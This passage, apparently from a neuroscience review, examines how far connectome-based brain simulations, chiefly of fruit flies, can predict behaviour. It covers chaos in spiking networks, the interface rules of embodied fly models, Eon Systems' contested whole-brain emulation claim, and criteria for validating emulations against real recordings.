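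*Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) notes that the balanced state arises from the network's own activity, without outside randomness. Its simulated networks of theta neurons, simple cells that build up to a spike smoothly, were chaotic. But *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) found the opposite for balanced networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every Lyapunov exponent was negative, except a zero one for a shift along the network's path in time, so tiny errors shrank even though the spikes were irregular. But Lyapunov exponents describe only very small errors, and they don't describe what happens after a disturbance large enough to add or remove a spike.

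How a single cell starts its spike therefore affects both whether errors grow in the network and where they grow. According to *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), the instability involves many neurons when spikes start gradually, but is confined to a group whose size doesn't increase with the network's when spikes start very sharply. A leaky integrate-and-fire model leaves out the start of the spike. That may not matter for predicting which neurons respond to sugar, but it could give the wrong answer about how long a prediction will hold.

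### What extra precision buys

When errors grow exponentially, better measurements buy very little time. If an error doubles every T milliseconds and starts as a fraction ε of its full size, it reaches full size after

t = T·log₂(1/ε)

Suppose the doubling time T is 20 ms, a value chosen for illustration and not measured in any brain. An error of one part in a million would then reach full size after about 20 doublings, or 400 ms. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by about ten doublings, or 200 ms.

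| Starting error | Time until the prediction fails |
|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 200 ms |
| One part in a million | 400 ms |
| One part in a billion | 600 ms |

Over a full minute, an error would double 3,000 times, so predicting that far ahead would require measuring the starting state to about one part in 10⁹⁰³, which no instrument could do. Computers also round ordinary double-precision numbers to about one part in 2⁵³, so two computers that round differently would disagree completely after about a second.

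The formula also understates a simulation's error, because it assumes the only error is in the starting state. A slightly wrong connection strength adds a new error every time the connection is active, even if the starting state was perfect.

### One extra spike in the cortex

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) tested how strongly the barrel cortex of living rats, which processes touch from the whiskers, amplifies a small disturbance. From recordings of voltage inside single neurons, they found that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the cells it contacts. If it contacted 1,000 cells, each would have about a 1 in 36 chance of firing an extra spike. They also recorded inside one neuron and outside its neighbours at the same time, and detected a rise in the local firing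 rate after a single spike.

The 28 extra spikes can't each produce 28 more, or there would be nearly 22,000 by the third step. Inhibition presumably cancels most of the increase, but the pattern of spikes has still changed, and that change is what matters for prediction.

London and colleagues calculated that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 mV for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They regard this variation as noise that carries no information. To compute reliably despite it, the cortex would have to use firing rates instead of the exact times of spikes, or produce very large, fast voltage jumps that stand out from the noise. They rarely saw such jumps, so they favoured the idea that the cortex uses firing rates.

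A simulated piece of brain can be run twice from the same state, which isn't possible in a rat. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did this with a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from the rat's touch cortex. The model's synapses sometimes fail at random to release transmitter, as real ones do. The researchers saved the state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the difference between the two runs' voltages had grown to more than half of that between unrelated runs.

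This speed comes partly from the noise, so it isn't a doubling time like the one in the formula. Nolte and colleagues then fixed the random numbers, which made the model deterministic, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually led to about the same difference. When they replayed recorded spikes to each neuron, so that its output could no longer affect its inputs, an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance, which shows that the amplification came from the loops.

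The same model also shows why London and colleagues' conclusion about rates may be too general. The thalamus relays touch signals to the cortex, and Nolte and colleagues fed the model spike trains that other researchers had recorded there while a whisker moved. Some neurons then fired at almost exactly the same times in every run. Most neurons lost this reliability when Nolte's team cut the feedback loops but kept the thalamic input. Feedback can therefore make a response either more or less repeatable, depending on the input.

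Recordings from mice support this. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the layer of barrel cortex that receives much of the thalamic input while mice touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. If spikes occurred at random, the variance of the number of spikes per touch would equal its average. The real variance was lower and often reached the minimum possible, which is above zero only because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike. For example, a neuron that averages 0.5 spikes per touch has a variance of at least 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random spikes.

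Small differences can sometimes affect behaviour, too. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker, and others in which stimulating one neuron in the barrel cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on the animal's behaviour. A model that predicts the average activity of thousands of neurons could miss such effects. These effects are probably exceptions, given how weak the one in the barrel cortex was.

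### Rhythms and the fly's compass

Feedback can help circuits give the same result despite disturbances, as many must. The two-cell circuit alternates for any value of *a* between 1.1 and 3, so a modeller who believes *a* is 2 can be wrong by 40 percent in either direction and still correctly predict a rhythm. Prinz and colleagues found the lobster's stomach rhythm in hundreds of thousands of different model circuits, so it is similarly tolerant.

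After a push, the cells in a stable rhythm also return to the same cycle, although they may be ahead of or behind where they would have been. If the push delays them by 50 ms, they will still be about 50 ms late after a thousand cycles, because nothing in the circuit corrects the delay. In a chaotic network, the same push would eventually change the whole pattern of activity.

The fly's ring of heading neurons works in a similar way. The neurons tuned to the fly's current direction form one patch of high activity, called a bump. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* describes how the bump tracks a living fly's turns, even in darkness, and stays in place when the fly stops. Neurons near the bump excite one another and keep it going, while inhibition across the rest of the ring stops a second bump from forming.

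Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge*, simulated this circuit with 60 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They inferred the connections from images of the cells' shapes and had no measurements of synaptic strength. They set every synapse to a strength of 20, then lowered two inhibitory classes to 15. This was enough to produce a bump of activity that followed a moving landmark, persisted in the dark and settled on one landmark when there were two. A single input spike could start a bump that lasted indefinitely. Feedback here turns a very small cause into a large effect, but the effect is the same kind of bump each time.

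The model has eight classes of synapse. Changing the strength of any one class by up to 50 percent seldom altered how the circuit behaved. When Kakaria and de Bivort varied all eight at once, and much more widely, only about 1.5 percent of 24,000 combinations worked. If each class independently had a 59 percent chance of an acceptable value, all eight would be acceptable only 1.5 percent of the time. The classes aren't independent, since a change in one can make up for a change in another, but the calculation shows that a circuit can tolerate large errors in any one strength and still fail in most random combinations.

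The bump's exact position is not robust in the model. In the dark, random input spikes make the bump drift at roughly the speed seen in real flies. The circuit repairs damage to the bump's shape, but it can't correct its position until the fly sees a landmark again. We can therefore predict that a fly in the dark will have one bump, but not where it will be after several minutes.

### Forecasting the weather and the climate

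Meteorologists can say roughly how much rain Paris gets in April, but not whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon next April. A forecast for that afternoon depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, and small errors in measuring that state grow until the forecast is useless. April's typical rainfall depends on things like sunlight and the position of the oceans, so estimates of it don't get worse as April gets further away.

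In a chaotic circuit, predictions of exactly when a neuron will spike may hold for a fraction of a second, or longer if errors grow slowly. As with weather forecasts, better measurements can't extend them very far. The same limit applies to predicting any behaviour that depends on those exact spikes, such as when an undisturbed animal turns. Strong sensory input can help, as it did in Nolte and colleagues' model, because it keeps pushing different runs towards the same activity.

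Chaos doesn't prevent a model from predicting a circuit's long-run behaviour, such as its average firing rates, whether it produces a rhythm, how often it makes the animal turn, and how silencing a group of neurons would change these. Variables that describe the whole nervous system, like those Brennan and Proekt used for the worm, may also stay predictable for longer than single neurons do. So chaos can't explain why a model gets an animal's average behaviour wrong. Incorrect connection strengths, missing signals or an unsuitable cell equation are more likely causes.

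Even without chaos, a small error can make a prediction of the brain's long-run average activity wrong. In the macaque model of Schuecker and colleagues, a few percent more input could set off runaway firing. Their theory, which follows the average rate of each group of neurons and ignores individual spikes, predicted the rates well in both the low-activity and the runaway state. But a modeller who knows the input only to within 10 percent can't tell which of the two states will occur.

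## A fly's wiring diagram run inside a simulated body

A brain model outputs a list of spikes. Predicting behaviour from these requires working out how they would move a body, and what the moving animal would then see, smell and touch. Shiu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they inferred feeding from a single motor neuron, MN9. Walking towards food is harder to infer from spikes because each step moves the antennae, which changes what the fly smells and so affects its next step.

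A small calculation shows how much this closed loop matters. Suppose a fly starts 30° off course and at each step turns by a fraction k of the angle that remains. After n steps, the remaining angle is

30°·(1 − k)ⁿ

With k = 0.1, the angle falls below 4° after 20 steps. A fly that starts on course never has to turn, so a second fly that starts 30° off and replays the first fly's commands stays 30° off. If the food is 20 mm away, the second fly is still about 10 mm from it after walking 20 mm.

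Finding food also seems to be an easy test to pass. In the formula, any k between 0 and 2 eventually brings the fly onto its course, so a simulated fly that turns in the right direction can succeed even if its steering is quite unlike a real fly's.

### What the interface decides

Modellers need an interface between the brain model and the body. It converts a stimulus into firing rates for particular sensory cells, and converts the firing of other cells into movement. A connectome shows which cells are sensory and which are motor, but it doesn't contain these conversions.

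Minnick and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, as two fixed rules. They put their network into NeuroMechFly, a model of a fly's body based on an X-ray scan. Eon Systems, which uses the same model, counts 87 independent joints. The physics simulator MuJoCo calculates how the legs push against the ground.

Every 50 ms, the program measures the odour on the two sides of the head and makes the smell receptor neurons fire about 120 times a second, a little faster on the side where the odour is stronger. It also measures how dark the upper part of each eye's view is. A dark view, which stands for a looming object, makes certain visual neurons fire up to 150 times a second. The network then runs for 50 ms, and the program counts the spikes in six pools of leg motor neurons, one for each leg.

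These counts set the size of the steps:

step size = 1 + 0.8·(c − b)/s

Here c is the recent spike count of one leg's pool, b is that pool's usual count, and s is the average usual count of all six pools. If an average pool fires 25 percent more than usual, its leg takes 20 percent larger steps. Everything else about walking comes from NeuroMechFly's own controller, which supplies the rhythm, the path of each joint and the reflexes for a stumbling leg.

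The rule adds up the activity of all the motor neurons of a leg, although different ones pull the leg in different directions, so it loses information that the network may contain. For example, a descending neuron called MDN makes real flies walk backwards. It activates leg motor neurons in the model, but the simulated body can only turn their activity into larger or smaller forward steps.

### Fifteen known pathways

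The network has 172,433 cells, with 35.7 million synapses grouped into 11.75 million connections. Minnick and colleagues kept every setting from Shiu and colleagues' model, including the strength of 0.275 mV per synapse, and fitted nothing to the new map.

Before using the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways in the network alone. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, stop working in a rewired control, and meet a criterion based on the behaviour of real flies.

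| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar taste; bitter taste; two tests of the looming detectors that trigger escape; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 |
| Worked in part or with an addition (4) | The last link of the escape pathway; the steering neuron DNa01; DNp09, which drives forward walking; MDN |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; the looming detector LC4 alone; LC16, which triggers retreat; LC10a, which helps direct courtship |

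The pass mark was fairly low. The network passed the sugar test because MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second. When those neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 stayed silent, whereas the same input brought it to about 80 percent of its maximum in Shiu and colleagues' model. The two networks use the same equations and the same 0.275 mV, so the maps must account for most of the difference. The newer map covers more neurons but contains fewer detected synapses, which probably makes many of its connections too weak.

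The escape pathway has the clearest results. Visual neurons called LPLC2 respond to looming objects and supply 6.5 percent of the input synapses of the giant fibre, the descending neuron that triggers a fast take-off. When LPLC2 neurons fired 40 times a second, the giant fibre fired about 45 times a second. LC4 neurons supply only 2.2 percent of its input synapses. They had no effect at 40 spikes a second, so LC4 alone counts as a failure, but they began to activate the giant fibre at 80 spikes a second.

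The giant fibre must then activate the motor neuron of the jump muscle. In the model it couldn't, because the map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, counting both sides, or about 0.5 percent of the motor neuron's input. In a real fly the two cells also have gap junctions, which the map leaves out. Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side to represent them. When each connection was as strong as 104 synapses, the motor neuron started to respond, and at 208 it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a single volley needs 162 synapses to make a silent cell fire. A failed test like this is useful when the model is simple enough to trace the failure to one missing part.

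From these tests, Minnick and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that a pathway works if it supplies at least about 2 percent of its target's input. Every pathway above this level that they tested on an identified neuron worked at some rate of stimulation, and seven pathways that supplied 0.03 percent or less did not. The only pathway in between was the giant fibre's, at 0.5 percent, so the boundary could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent.

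The rule probably applies only to neurons with many inputs, because whether a model cell reaches threshold depends on how many synapses are active, not on their share of the total. In the fly-brain model, steady input has to deliver a calculated 5,100 or so synaptic events a second. If a cell has 5,000 input synapses, 2 percent of them is 100, which can deliver this at 51 spikes a second each. If it has 500, 2 percent is 10, and each would need 510 spikes a second, more than the refractory period allows. Minnick and colleagues propose testing the rule in living flies, where a pathway that supplies a few percent of a neuron's input should drive it and one that supplies a hundredth of that should fail.

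Two of the seven passes are also less convincing than they look. DNa02 and PFL3 passed because activating them on one side increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side. But in the simulated body, more activity produces larger steps, which turn the fly away from that side. A real fly turns towards that side, because DNa02 shortens the steps there.

This is probably because the network is silent unless something drives it, the same problem that kept Phantom from affecting feeding in Shiu and colleagues' model. A neuron can't turn the fly by reducing the activity of leg neurons that aren't firing. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random background input, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but slightly too little to pass. DNa01 gave a better result in the body. With the smell receptors active and all the hand-written turning rules switched off, activating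 the left DNa01 turned the fly 116° left, and activating the right one turned it 150° right. In the silent network, activating the left one had turned the fly 219° right.

Background activity does not fully solve the problem, because just 2 random inputs a second to each neuron pushed the sugar response below the pass mark. A real fly steers and tastes sugar with the same brain, so the model must be missing something besides uniform background activity.

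### Too many active Kenyon cells

Smell receptor neurons pass their signals to projection neurons, which pass them on to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in a brain region called the mushroom body. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells respond to a given odour, and different odours activate different cells. In the simulated network, 68 percent responded. Minnick and colleagues compared the most active 5 percent of cells for two odours and found that 90 percent were the same, so the network barely distinguished the odours.

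The problem comes from a loop between the projection neurons and the local neurons next to them. Before any odour arrives, the whole system can stay silent. Once the receptors fire even five times a second, the loop switches on, and 67 percent of the Kenyon cells keep firing after the input stops. The loop therefore has two lasting states, like the two-cell circuit with strong inhibition, and the network's recent history determines which state the loop is in.

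Part of the excess comes from APL, which excites the Kenyon cells in the model because of a transmitter error. Correcting the error reduced the active share from 68 to 42 percent, which is still far too high. The larger cause seems to be 105 local neurons that, according to the software's predictions, release acetylcholine. In a fly, much of the excitation from such neurons passes through gap junctions, but the model treats each of their chemical synapses as a full-strength connection.

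Minnick and colleagues scaled the output of these 105 neurons to 0.15 of its original strength, which reduced the active share to 6 percent and the overlap between the two odours to 36 percent. They had set an acceptable range of 3 to 15 percent for the active share before trying any values, but 0.15 is still a fitted number, so they report results for this "matched" network separately from those for the original one.

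Silencing cell types one at a time would have given a poor idea of the cause. The 105 neurons belong to 11 types. Silencing the most important type alone reduced the active share to 50 percent, and silencing any other type alone left it between 66 and 68 percent. Adding up these separate effects predicted that 40 percent would remain active with all 11 types silenced, but only 3 percent did.

### Walking to food

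For the main test, Minnick and colleagues put 20 simulated flies into nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. The flies differed only in their random input and starting conditions. The researchers compared the original network with one whose mushroom body they had disconnected and with a rewired control, which kept the number and sign of every neuron's connections but shuffled its partners.

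| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 30.25 (95 percent) |
| Rewired | 5.80 (18 percent) |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 (11 percent) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7 percent) |

Every fly with the original wiring reached at least 27 sources, while the rewired flies reached at most 11. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so something in the original wiring matters a great deal for this task. To see what, we need to look at the rule that makes the fly turn.

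When the odour is attractive, the legs on the side with the stronger odour take smaller steps, which turns the fly towards it. The program multiplies the size of these steps by

1 − 0.8·e·v

but never by less than 0.3. The number e depends only on the odour. If D is the difference between the two sides divided by their average, then e = tanh((500·D)²), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the difference grows. The number v, the valence, comes from the network. It is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, scaled to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. When v is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side instead, and the fly turns away.

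When the odour is 0.2 percent stronger on the left, e is 0.76. With the original wiring, v averages 1.41 and the left legs' steps shrink by 70 percent, the most the rule allows. With the rewired network, v is 0.11 and the steps shrink by only 7 percent, so the fly fails because it barely turns.

The network receives almost no information about which way to turn. At the same 0.2 percent difference, the left receptors fire an average of 120.16 times a second and the right ones 119.84. The hand-written rule receives the difference directly and multiplies it by 500. As Minnick and colleagues state, this rule computes the turn, and the connectome supplies only the odour's valence, or how attractive it is.

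Other experiments show that the turn depends little on the network. In an arena with three sources behind a wall, flies without a working mushroom body reached none of them in 20 runs. With v fixed at 0.7, these flies reached all three sources in every run, so one constant can replace 4,608 neurons in this task. The intact mushroom body also supplied a nearly constant value. Its output neurons produced about 154 spikes in each 50 ms step, and the average for a run varied by less than 1 percent across all 180 runs.

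The comparison with the rewired network shows that the real wiring carries activity from the smell receptors through several layers to the right output neurons, and that shuffled wiring doesn't. It is much weaker evidence about how a fly finds food. A simple program that is given the location of every source and walks straight at the nearest one reaches 29 of the 32 if it stops at walls, which is fewer than the simulated fly reaches. It reaches all 32 if it slides along the walls. So once a fly knows which way to turn, most of the remaining task is avoiding walls. The simulated fly relies on a hand-written rule to avoid them, although the DNa02 neurons can influence which way it turns.

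To test whether the flies needed their senses, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from each run and replayed them in a fly that started 30° to one side. The replays reached 2 percent of an arena's sources on average, compared with 94 percent for flies that started at the same angle with their senses on. This confirms that the task needs a closed loop, as we would expect from the calculation with k, and the result doesn't depend on what computed the turns.

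Simulated flies still reached an average of 2.5 of the three sources after losing a random 20 percent of the neurons not directly involved in the interface. But after losing the 1 percent of neurons with the most synapses, none could reach a source, mainly because the leg motor neurons almost stopped firing.

### Learning to avoid an odour

Real flies learn to avoid an odour that comes with something unpleasant, because dopamine weakens synapses from Kenyon cells to some of the mushroom body's output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added a similar rule to 8,377 connections in the simulation. Over six training episodes, they switched on an artificial dopamine signal while the simulated fly walked in the odour. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 simulated flies had reached the odour's source before training, but afterwards they turned away and none reached it.

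In the original network, however, flies that received the dopamine signal without the odour also turned away, so this wasn't learning about the odour. The loop in the smell system keeps most Kenyon cells firing with or without an odour, so dopamine weakens their synapses in both cases. In the matched network, few Kenyon cells fire without an odour, and only flies that received the odour and the dopamine signal together avoided the source. The original model, which had no fitted parameters, therefore produced the right change in behaviour for the wrong reason, and scaling one class of synapse corrected the cause.

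The result also depends on the interface. When Minnick and colleagues calculated the valence by adding the spike counts of all the output neurons, instead of subtracting those of the neurons that promote avoidance, the trained flies kept walking to the odour. The change in the synapses was much the same in some of these runs, but that sum can never be negative, so the rule could not make the fly turn away. Subtracting is sensible, since experiments in real flies show that these neurons have opposite effects. But a modeller unaware of those experiments could have concluded from the same network that flies can't learn to avoid odours.

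### Walking without a connectome

A simulated fly can walk realistically without a connectome. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind built one that walks and flies, and described it in a 2024 preprint and in *Nature* in 2025. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), the body has 67 parts that can move in 102 independent ways. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the movements of real flies recorded on video. Given a command such as walking forward at 2 cm a second, the network computes the joint movements.

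Vaxenburg and colleagues wanted to know how commands from the nervous system become body movements, and for this purpose the trained network is a reasonable stand-in for the circuits that control the muscles. They didn't present it as a copy of those circuits, and hoped to use a connectome of the nerve cord later. Their fly shows that lifelike walking can come entirely from training on real movements, so if another simulated fly walks well, that doesn't by itself show that its connectome contributed.

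### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. Human Progress reposted the company's announcement, which presents the fly as the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. BAAIWorm had closed that loop in 2024, but it simulated fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

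Eon Systems combines the brain model by Shiu and colleagues with the NeuroMechFly body. According to the company, the brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms. Sugar in the simulated world activates taste neurons, and simulated dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. A handful of neurons control everything the body does. DNa01 and DNa02 set turning, oDN1 sets forward speed, antennal descending neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then carry out the movements.

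The account compares these cells to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which we can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating its engine. The comparison is fair for asking which behaviour the brain model selects. But it also means that the trained controllers produce the smooth walking in the video, so the walking isn't evidence for the brain model.

The same account lists other limits. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. Output from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model feeds into the simulated brain but is "somewhat 'decorative'", since it has little influence on what the fly does. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which often work in groups, but Eon's fly uses only a few. The company also says its results don't prove that structure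 alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

These qualifications are much more careful than the claim to have uploaded a fly, which drew most of the criticism. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long supported preserving brains in the hope of uploading them, called the video misleading. He argued that fly researchers still lack measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that collecting them will take years and possibly decades. In his view, a true upload would need more than 100,000 neurons whose activity matches that of a real fly doing the same things. That standard is demanding but close to the ordinary meaning of "upload", and Eon has not shown such a match.

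Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's was better because the company hadn't published the details. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and told The Transmitter that it might be better to call the fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

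Turaga's point is probably right about walking but less so about eating. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar almost never activated MN9 after they shuffled the connection weights. A fly with a shuffled brain might therefore walk just as well but rarely eat when it reached the food. Eon could test this by repeating the demonstration with rewired controls, but its account doesn't report any.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

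Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by building a simulated fly that was clearly not a copy of the real animal. *The digital sphinx*, posted about two weeks after Eon's announcement, describes a fly body controlled through the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. The body's senses feed into the worm's 302 neurons, and an artificial neural network, the decoder, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers left the worm network fixed and trained the artificial parts by reinforcement learning, which rewarded movements resembling those of a real fly, and the simulated body learned to walk like a fly.

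It isn't hard to see how a decoder can do this. A walking fly usually swings three of its legs together and the other three half a cycle later. Suppose one cell in the worm network has activity that rises and falls as cos(ωt), where t is time and ω sets the speed of the rhythm. The decoder can multiply this signal by 1 for three of the legs and by −1 for the others. If a second cell's activity follows sin(ωt), the decoder can also produce any delay φ it needs, because

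cos φ·cos(ωt) + sin φ·sin(ωt) = cos(ωt − φ)

Training then only has to find suitable multipliers. A real leg has several joints, and their movements aren't simple waves, but the decoder also has many more signals to combine and can change their shapes.

Successful walking through a trained decoder is therefore very weak evidence that the network behind the decoder resembles a fly's brain. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, since all the learning happens in the artificial parts. They hadn't tested one, and the reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the paper, asked them to. One reviewer also pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm. Another suspected that the worm network would do less well at non-rhythmic behaviours, such as navigating by sight. Both objections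 seem reasonable, but walking still wouldn't show that a connectome is right.

The problem extends beyond decoders. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* uses the fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network, which learns to start walking, go straight and turn. The layout is biologically correct, but training determines what signals pass through it. Minnick and colleagues say that once the parameters have been fitted, we can no longer ask how much the wiring alone explains. They are right about the wiring alone, but we can still ask how much the wiring adds, as Lappalainen and colleagues did by withholding parts of it from their models.

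### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, Google, Janelia and their partners released the finished connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within days, TechSpot reported, programmers were using it to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. In the *Doom* project, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the programmer's own rules convert neural activity into game controls. Damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons, and the programmer hopes the network will learn from this. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes the *Super Mario 64* video, in which Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

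Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which the player cuts flying blocks in time with music. Its author said it had been trained too heavily on a single song and fails on others. It also makes little use of what it sees, so it has mostly memorised a sequence of movements, much like the replayed leg commands in Minnick and colleagues' experiment. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome or use training to adjust the strengths of the connectome's connections. Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point".

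He sees some value in the demonstrations. They have introduced many people to a real scientific dataset, and some of the experiments with more realistic learning might lead to useful research. But a game is an odd test for a fly's brain. Nobody knows what a fly would do with a game controller, so even a demonstration with a complete loop couldn't be checked against a real fly's behavior.

### From the nerve cord to the muscles

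In most of these simulated flies, a borrowed controller sets the walking rhythm, whereas a real fly's nerve cord generates it. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes evidence for a dedicated network in the nerve cord that lets even headless flies walk. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated the nerve cord's connectome to look for the central pattern generator for walking, a circuit that, like the two-cell circuit, produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Minnick and colleagues credit this work with identifying a small circuit that generates the walking rhythm. Future models could use this circuit to time the steps.

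The nerve cord matters for more than rhythm. Minnick and colleagues take their map from Bates and colleagues' *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which describes many local loops that run from sensory neurons to the neurons that control the body. Long-distance neurons link these loops to one another and to the brain. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so it lacks the loops located there. Minnick and colleagues' network includes them, but they are little used because the interface doesn't pass signals from the legs back to the network. NeuroMechFly's own controller handles the leg reflexes instead.

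At the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in November 2026, Janelia researchers showed a model that connects the nerve cord to the body in much more detail. They had linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, in Chinese). This anatomy replaces many of the choices that Eon made by hand. It can also distinguish a neuron that bends the leg from one that straightens it, which a rule that adds up a whole leg's motor neurons can't do.

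The model still relies on machine learning to fill in what the anatomy doesn't provide. When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons showed activity like that in living flies making similar movements. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward also made it turn. These tests are more informative than lifelike walking alone because they compare particular neurons in the model with the same neurons in the animal. The Janelia team had not yet released the model, so other laboratories couldn't check whether a version with shuffled connections and the same training would do as well.

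## How to tell whether a brain simulation is right

How much we learn from seeing a simulated fly walk to food depends on how often a wrong brain model would produce the same behavior. Suppose we give a model a 10 percent chance of being right, and a right model would make the fly walk convincingly 90 percent of the time. If wrong models would do so 80 percent of the time, because a trained controller moves the legs, seeing the fly walk raises the chance that the model is right to only 11 percent. If right models pass another test 90 percent of the time and wrong models pass it 5 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance from 10 to 67 percent.

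These percentages are only illustrative, but walking seems to be an easy test, since a simulated fly body could walk with a worm's connectome feeding its trained decoder. We can also infer little about brain activity from the behaviour it produces. Recording whether a fly goes left, right or straight ahead gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information per observation, while the fly's brain has more than 100,000 neurons.

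Behaviour is better evidence that a simulation is right when the model predicts something specific and unexpected. For example, Shiu and colleagues' model predicted that the Ir94e taste neurons suppress feeding. They tested this by activating those neurons in live flies, which is a much more demanding test than watching flies behave as usual.

### Simulation and emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction in the 2025 *State of Brain Emulation* survey. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce their internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Every model leaves something out, so whether it can be an emulation depends on the level chosen. For example, a network of integrate-and-fire cells has no ion channels,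 so it could emulate a brain at the level of spikes but not at the level of channels.

The survey also defines a "minimal brain emulation", which must reach a set level on several scales. The table shows the two ends of each scale and where the fly-brain model of Shiu and colleagues falls.

| Property | Lowest level | Highest level | The fly-brain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | One fly's connectome, with some weak connections missing |
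| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | 91 percent of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | None |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Several compartments per neuron | Single points that spike |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems | None |
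| Time resolution | None | Microseconds or finer | Individual spikes |

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. The fly-brain model barely qualifies, and BAAIWorm does not.

A model that meets the minimum may still be inaccurate, so someone has to compare it with an animal. For example, a modeller could add plasticity and five neuromodulators to the fly-brain model and get all of them wrong. The model would then score higher on these scales even though its predictions had become worse.

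Checking a simulation against a real brain is hard because so much data is missing. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Most of them track calcium, typically at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. They last minutes or hours, and the animal usually can't move its head. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals. Very few datasets contain both the activity and the wiring of the same individual's brain.

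### Matching recorded activity

The weakest test of a model's internal activity is whether the model can reproduce a recording used to build it. A model could pass by storing the recording and playing it back. Ordinary fitting can do nearly the same thing when there are many more unknowns than measurements.

The zebrafish dataset described below records 71,721 neurons at 7,879 moments. We could fit a linear model to it in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity one moment earlier. For each neuron we would have 7,878 equations, one for each step, and 71,721 unknown weights. With noisy data the equations will almost certainly be independent, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the recording exactly. These sets would give different predictions of what happens when somebody silences a neuron, as the two models of one cell did.

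If a wiring diagram narrowed each neuron's possible inputs to 500, there would be almost 16 equations for every unknown. A wrong model could then no longer fit the data perfectly just because it had so many weights.

### Predicting activity not used in fitting

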